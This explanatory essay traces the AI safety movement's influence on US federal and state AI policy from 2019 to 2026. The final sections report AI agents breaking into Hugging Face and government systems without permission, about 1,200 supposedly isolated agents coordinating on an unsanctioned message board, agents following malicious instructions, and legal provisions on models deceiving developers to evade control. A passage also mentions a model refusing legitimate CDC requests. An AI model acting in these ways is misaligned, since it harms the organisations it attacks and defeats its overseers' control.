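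Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced three steps that no law required Anthropic to take. The company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

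The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Christiano guessed that his own early work had brought powerful AI forward by about the same amount. A single company or researcher can do little to slow AI by stopping alone, and people have used this as a reason to carry on.

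On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they would measure ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to cooperate. He warned that the measure is easy to cheat and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also warned that companies would respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which the measure doesn't capture well.

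An agreement would also carry legal risks. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes Musk's xAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal pact between competitors. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the companies can discuss safety, but Altman has said that they needn't wait for one.

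## How did the movement gain a place in Washington before 2025?

Supporters and critics of the AI safety movement agree that Washington had far too few people who understood AI. The movement sought influence mainly by supplying them. Its donors paid for research institutes that could advise officials, and for training and salaries that helped technically educated people become officials. They began years before most politicians took an interest in AI. When ChatGPT made the subject urgent, many of the experts available to Congress and the White House had some connection with the movement.

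### From Georgetown to the White House

The first large investment was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy launched at Georgetown University in January 2019. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University*, the grantmaker expected people to demand government action more often as AI improved. It thought the results would depend on details that nobody could yet foresee, so it wanted good advisers in place beforehand. It also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, since a country can lead the world in a technology and still have a terrible accident with it or provoke an arms race.

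CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. He had also worked for years in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Several of his colleagues came from the intelligence agencies and the military. Officials would listen to people with these backgrounds more readily than they might have listened to a philosopher from Oxford.

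Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might attract regulation too early, which could do harm, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House about two years later, but Open Philanthropy still gave CSET another $38.9 million in August 2021, bringing its total to about $102 million. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. It had a few other backers, including the Hewlett Foundation, whose $2 million grant to Georgetown University supported CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity.

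Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed the cybersecurity programme at Georgetown's CSET, to help with AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows federal offices to borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan later became President Biden's special adviser on AI.

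After leaving the White House, Matheny took over RAND, a research organisation that has worked on national security for about 75 years. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April for research on the risks of advanced AI, $10 million in May for biosecurity, and $10.5 million in October. Open Philanthropy reports that Matheny divided the October grant among several projects, including a policy training programme and a centre for research on China. He could decide how to spend all the money from the three grants, so the donors were backing him at least as much as RAND.

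### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits experts in AI and biotechnology, trains them, and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon can pay the fellows' salaries, so a senator with a small budget can add an expert to the staff at no cost.

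Few people outside Washington had heard of Horizon until October 2023, when the reporter Brendan Bordelon investigated it in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow, although Young's worked mainly on biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI companies, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two of the most important committees for AI rules.

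Horizon told Politico that it pursued no policy goals, did not choose fellows for their views on AI risk and did not direct them to particular offices. However, Open Philanthropy said in a document last updated in August 2022 that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Ethics specialists objected to the arrangement because the donors had ties to AI companies.

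Placing staff did not necessarily change policy. Fellows appeared to be helping with AI bills, and two attended a closed Senate forum, but Bordelon did not identify a provision that a senator had adopted because of a fellow. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagreed about AI risk and export controls, and some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments. The method was also older than Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had long placed scientists in Congress, and *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the charity of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had indirectly paid the salaries of White House science staff.

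The longer-term effect may be on careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, found that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. By July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni and was recruiting again, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). By the Washington Examiner's count, it had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, which gave the network some protection against a change of government.

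### Hearings, private meetings and new groups

When Congress held hearings on AI in 2023, several witnesses came from institutions that the movement had funded. Matheny testified to Senate homeland security committee members in March (Matheny, 2023) and to a subcommittee on the armed forces in April. In June he and CSET's new director, Dewey Murdick, were two of the five witnesses at a House science hearing (Hendrix, 2023). Murdick was also one of three witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on advanced technologies in September (U.S. Senate, 2023). Another was Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said such testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

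Much of the persuasion happened in private. In April, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at another donor's network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, and stressed that it was not a RAND report. A RAND spokesperson later confirmed the email's contents to Politico and said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it was not yet final.

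New groups also appeared. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy grew out of an effective altruist think tank that Open Philanthropy supported. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which began in August 2023 with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance, told Semafor within two months that it had met two dozen lawmakers. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard, was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Late in 2023, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy registered their first lobbyists. Each spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter, as Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. These sums are small for Washington, and the movement had spent about a thousand times as much on CSET as on either lobbying effort, so most of its influence came from research and personal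 contacts.

### National security and China

The witnesses rarely talked about extinction. Matheny's April testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, military AI in China and Russia, and the danger that hostile groups might get hold of advanced systems. In September, Alstott warned in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) that AI could help one person start a pandemic. He mentioned the movement's older fear only as "progressively more general intelligence", in the middle of a list that included bioweapons, cyberweapons and nuclear weapons.

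There were good practical reasons for this. A committee on the armed forces has the power and the staff to act on a foreign threat, but it has no procedure for a machine that escapes human control. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported him saying that fear of the most advanced models was not enough for legislation, and that he needed to know which harm he would be trying to stop. Engineered pandemics and stolen models are harms of the kind he meant. Republicans and Democrats also agreed about China when they agreed about little else.

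The law also favoured arguments about national security. A president can restrict exports or demand information from companies without a new act of Congress, but only under statutes that concern national security and defence. In an interview with Buchanan in *International AI Policy* (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, Gregory Allen of CSIS said that officials have to give the justification the law requires but don't have to list every reason they had in mind.

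Matheny and Alstott appear to have been sincere in their arguments about security. They had spent much of their careers in intelligence, and the dangers they described were real. Some of their proposals also served both national security and AI safety. Matheny wanted the government to develop controls inside AI chips that would stop anyone from training a large model without safeguards. These controls would be as useful against a careless American company as against a hostile state.

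But the approach had a drawback, which Open Philanthropy had foreseen in 2019. People who hear that AI will decide the contest with China may well conclude that America should build it faster. The Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI partly reflected this view. Buchanan described it as the clearest statement of how the government hoped to accelerate AI and keep the American lead. He saw no conflict between speed and safety, and compared AI with the railways, where trains went faster after companies and the government agreed on safety standards. The movement's central claim, however, was that AI developers might not get the chance to learn from accidents as railway companies can.

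### How a number became a rule

The movement's most traceable contribution to American policy is the compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a legal duty applies.

Regulators would like to single out dangerous models, but nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before it exists. The amount of computation is a rough substitute. More computation generally gives a more capable model, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. To estimate it, engineers use a simple formula:

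training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training text, the computer does about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations. A model half that size would need the same number if it trained on twice as much text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, or about a three-hundredth as many.

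Several people connected to the movement proposed such a line in 2023. In April Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Singularity Institute who now led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, published a list of ideas that Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). He suggested export controls on models that had used more computation than, for example, a billion dollars could then buy. He was speaking for himself. In 2019 he had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, which at the time worried about regulating too early.

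The same month, Matheny told senators that the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters of AI chips and large training runs. This early Cold War law gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Matheny's example of a large run was 10^27 "bit operations", a smaller unit than ordinary operations. If a calculation with 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, his example equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations.

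The figure of 10^26 appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had grown out of the Future of Humanity Institute, and some of his co-authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper offered the number only as an example, in an appendix, and made no firm recommendation. Anderljung and his co-authors liked a threshold because it was simple and objective, and because anyone who could afford the computing, which then cost about $100 million or more, could also afford to comply. It would also exempt universities and small companies.

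They acknowledged the threshold's faults. Better methods let developers get more capability from the same computation, so dangerous models could eventually fall below a fixed threshold. They suggested lowering it by a formula, much as some American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. A company could also release a model just under the threshold, and someone else could then train it further. In September Alstott proposed security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he said was several times more than any existing system had used.

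Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the same figure. A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the government about it, including how it was protecting the model from theft and what its safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report any that, among other things, could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days, although real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed.

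The order only required companies to report. It did not let the government license or stop a model, and as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, it did not require companies to run safety tests or protect their models. But a company that had to report its precautions would look irresponsible if it had taken none. By July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the general threshold, although *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that one biological model appeared to exceed the lower one. A rule that placed no immediate burden on companies was presumably easier for the industry to accept.

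### Who wrote the executive order?

RAND helped. A few days before the signing, Matheny told his staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. Politico later reported that Alstott and his colleagues had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the threshold. RAND said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions.

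Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further, claiming in the committee's letter to RAND (2024) that the order had captured all six proposals in Alstott's testimony. The order did cover most of his subjects, including large clusters and the screening of synthetic DNA, but it didn't adopt RAND's strongest measures. Alstott wanted developers to be required to secure their models, and the order made this a reporting requirement. It also left out the independent assessment he wanted, which could have held back an unsafe model.

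Most of the order had little to do with the movement. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) runs to 36 pages and deals with privacy, discrimination, jobs, health care, housing and the government's own use of AI. *White House Lays Down Marker with Executive Order on AI* (Triolo and Perera, 2023) notes that the order consolidated much of the administration's earlier work. That work included the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. After ChatGPT, a Democratic White House would almost certainly have issued an order on AI even without the movement.

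Matheny had publicly proposed the reporting duty and its unusual legal basis six months before the signing, and people in the same network had published the threshold number. Buchanan already thought computing power was important and might have come up with a threshold without RAND, but he had come from CSET. Without the movement, the order seems unlikely to have contained this rule in this form.

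The order's threshold of 10^26 operations also remained in use after the order ended. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this threshold as a standard for extra scrutiny, and California's lawmakers used it in SB 1047. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that a government can run such a reporting system, but adds that the companies supplied the figures themselves and that nobody tested whether the system would catch a company that lied.

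### The chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, without a licence. The decision came almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot's release can't have prompted it.

Buchanan told CSIS that the controls came from a group of officials, including himself, Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire. They believed that AI would matter greatly for national security and that it depended on computing power, and they saw that America and its allies controlled most of the supply chain for the chips. Before he joined the government, Buchanan had argued in print that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI. The movement's best claim to some of the credit for the controls is his work at CSET and Matheny's decision to bring him to the White House.

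The claim is fairly weak. The official reason for the controls was that China was using American chips to modernise its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, and Allen noted that Chinese procurement records supported this. A few weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had announced that America should keep as large a lead as possible in a few technologies, including computing. The first Trump administration had already used some of the same tools. All of these people could want China to have fewer chips without being worried about misaligned AI. The movement probably influenced the timing of the controls and how closely they targeted the chips that train large models, but some restriction would very likely have come anyway. Buchanan has said that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

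It is harder to judge whether the controls reduced the danger the movement cares about. A larger American lead might give American companies time to be careful, but it might also convince China's government that it is in a race.

### The companies' promises and the AI Safety Institute

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, with some help from outside experts. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The commitments applied mainly to models more powerful than those already on sale, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

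ChatGPT's success explains why the White House wanted promises and why companies were ready to give them. The companies were facing talk of regulation, and promises would restrict them less than a law. The movement helped shape some of what they promised. The research centre that Paul Christiano founded had tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources, so the companies had already seen an outside test for dangerous abilities. According to Buchanan, the commitments became the basis of a code of conduct that the G7 countries adopted on the day Biden signed his order.

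The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after the order, during the British government's summit on AI safety. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards but does not regulate. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. He had helped invent RLHF and was one of the movement's most respected researchers. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) attacked the appointment from the right, portraying him as part of an effective altruist pipeline into government.

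OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the institute test their models before release. Buchanan stressed that everything was voluntary, with "no binding anything" from the institute. He thought its expertise, such as Christiano's, was part of the attraction. Employees at the companies had told him they knew little about biology and were glad of help from government scientists who did. By late 2024, ten governments with similar bodies had formed an international network.

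After Britain set up an AI safety institute, an American counterpart was likely. Without the movement, the American institute might have concentrated on bias and reliability, which the standards agency already worked on. Christiano's presence made the institute more likely to look for signs that a model could escape control. He could advise a company to delay a release but could not force it to.

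### What a president can sign

Everything described so far came from the executive branch. Congress held hearings but passed no law on frontier AI. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing, but it did not become law. In May 2024 a group of senators produced a plan for AI policy with a section on safeguarding against AI's risks. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took this as a sign of the movement's political relevance but doubted that its efforts had changed the AI companies' long-term ambitions. By then IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were lobbying against strict rules for advanced models.

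A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, whereas repealing a law takes a majority in both houses of Congress and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Congress had not authorized the institute by law either, and its agreements with the companies were voluntary. The export controls had a firmer basis in legislation, but that legislation also allowed the executive to relax them.

Scholars at the Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, also disputed the legal basis of the reporting duty, arguing that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act. Congress had meant the act to help the government obtain goods for the country's defence, they wrote, and demanding information about software had little to do with that.

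Putting the duty in such a broad order also created a political risk, because anyone who repealed the order for other reasons would repeal the threshold too. Republicans who might have accepted a rule about national security disliked the parts on discrimination, and Cruz described the order as a plan to control what Americans could say.

In April 2024 two of RAND's own researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Donald Trump promised during his campaign to repeal the order. In December, with 42 days left in office, Buchanan still expected far more continuity than change, because he didn't think the main ideas were particularly partisan. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service records in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

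## What happened to that influence under the second Trump administration?

Trump's officials spent 2025 dismantling much of what the AI safety movement had helped build in Washington. In 2026 they asked the leading AI companies to adopt several measures that advocates had wanted for years, including outside audits, but kept these measures voluntary. The enforceable rules came from California and New York, where advocates put more of their effort after the White House turned against them.

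### The repeals of 2025

After Trump rescinded Biden's order, companies no longer had to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Three days later he signed a replacement that told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Trump later called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

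In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre could still make voluntary agreements with companies to test their models. But Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, to look for hidden flaws in foreign systems, and to resist foreign regulation of American technology. He did not mention models that escape human control. In September the centre published the results of real safety tests, which also gave customers a reason to buy American. It reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

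The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was likewise mostly about speed. Its title began "Winning the Race", and it proposed faster construction of data centres, more exports of American AI and fewer rules. But it also conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and called for research on how to interpret and control them. It proposed stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which Jeff Alstott of RAND had asked for in 2023, and location checks for advanced chips, which were similar to the on-chip controls that Jason Matheny had recommended. These two proposals probably survived because politicians could support them without worrying about misaligned AI.

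Trump loosened the export controls on AI chips despite the national security argument for them. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 chips were much more powerful than those Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls.

### California and New York

Congress can override state laws, which a president can't do alone. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

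Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz had negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect musicians and children, but she withdrew her support at the last moment. Once the ban was certain to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it. AI safety groups had campaigned against it alongside child-safety organisations, state attorneys general and Republican governors, who had far more influence with Republican senators. The movement could not have won that vote alone, though it benefited a good deal from the result.

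California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The AI safety groups Encode and the Secure AI Project were among its sponsors, and Anthropic endorsed it. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's order. Its main duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must

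- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also must not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

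The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers weapons, cyberattacks and a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. The law also addresses a danger that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been describing for two decades, that a machine would deceive its developer to get round its controls. A company must report such deception if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

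SB 53 doesn't let California stop a release, and the legislature dropped an earlier version's requirement for independent audits. New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law. The revised act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

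Hochul signed about a week after Trump issued an executive order, on 11 December 2025, to discourage such laws. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list could lose some of their broadband money, which Cruz had also tried to use as leverage in the Senate. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

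An executive order can't void a state law by itself, so the effect of Trump's order depends on judges, federal agencies and Congress. The order singled out only Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, and the law firm Pillsbury reported that the Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against that law. But the order also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the right to free speech, a description that could be stretched to cover SB 53. In June 2026, according to Pillsbury, members of both parties were circulating a draft federal law that would temporarily override some state rules.

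### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the government's most serious conflict with an AI company was over limits on military use of its models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the models were not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

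On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its models without the limits. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which contradicted calling it a danger. In 2023 Matheny had recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their largest models. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

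The designation was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, and that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and took seriously his fear that an overly constrained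 model might shut down during a military operation.

That fear looks weak for the two disputed limits, which by Lin's account existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used its models. But a model's training can also make it refuse work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

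Anthropic has asked the Washington court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. If the decision stands, any company that insists on a safety limit in a military contract will risk losing much more than the contract. Anthropic estimates its own losses in the billions of dollars.

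### Mythos and the order of June 2026

While the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it. The White House drafted an order on testing such models and invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. He cancelled the event, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Less than two weeks later, he signed a very similar order without a ceremony (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

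The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The head of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

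Trump's order applies to models based on what they can do, while Biden's was based on how much computation went into training them. But the only ability Trump's order covers is hacking, the test is classified so outsiders can't check it, and developers can decline to take part. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He was partly right, because the AI Safety Institute had already tested models before release by agreement with their developers, but the new order gave the work to agencies with much more power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that a hostile official could use that power against a company such as Anthropic.

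### The accord of 29 September

The Mythos announcement was a warning about what people could do with a model, but over the summer models broke into outside systems themselves. In July a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In August the evaluator METR published an investigation which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed one. In September Nextgov, a government technology news site, reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

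On 29 September 2026 Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that a company training frontier models should have:

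1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same.
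4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, though its text says laws or regulations may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

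The accord contained no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to convene the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet all its deadlines before anyone outside it had examined a model.

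| Measure | What it asks for | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Early government access to models that are very good at hacking | Nothing: taking part is voluntary |
| White House Accord and its deadlines | Internal controls, a safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
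| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

A million dollars is trivial for companies of this size, so the bad publicity of a state lawsuit may deter them more. The state laws could also give the accord some indirect force. SB 53 penalises large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks, so a company that writes the accord's controls into its framework could be penalised in California for neglecting them. States can also use other laws. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, claiming that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

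### Why did a hostile administration do this?

Advocates had prepared much of the accord's content. In 2023 Alstott asked for independent assessments, and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that companies trying to build AGI need an internal audit team that reports to the board. Schuett and his colleagues also surveyed 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and 98% agreed that such companies should commission outside audits of their models. The word "alignment" also now appears in a document that Trump signed.

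The design could also have come from finance. Since 2002 American law has required listed companies to maintain internal financial controls, have an outside auditor check their accounts, and give an independent board committee oversight of the audit. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the AI task force and used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces those rules. He probably didn't need an AI safety researcher to suggest auditors. Schuett borrowed the idea from corporate practice too, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the movement influenced the accord.

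Groundwork also can't explain the timing, because the proposals were just as available in January 2025, when Trump repealed Biden's order. Since then, a model had suddenly become able to find flaws in the world's software, and models had then begun breaking into real organisations. The June order came less than two months after the Mythos announcement and dealt with the ability that had frightened the banks. The accord came within weeks of the companies' disclosures and has a clause about models that hack. Basu treats the accord as Washington's answer to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. This is good evidence that the incidents prompted the government to act, although they didn't determine what it would do.

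Even people in the movement responded more strongly to the incidents than to the arguments. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that they had read LessWrong for years and found Yudkowsky's case intellectually convincing, but that the danger hadn't felt real until the attack on Hugging Face.

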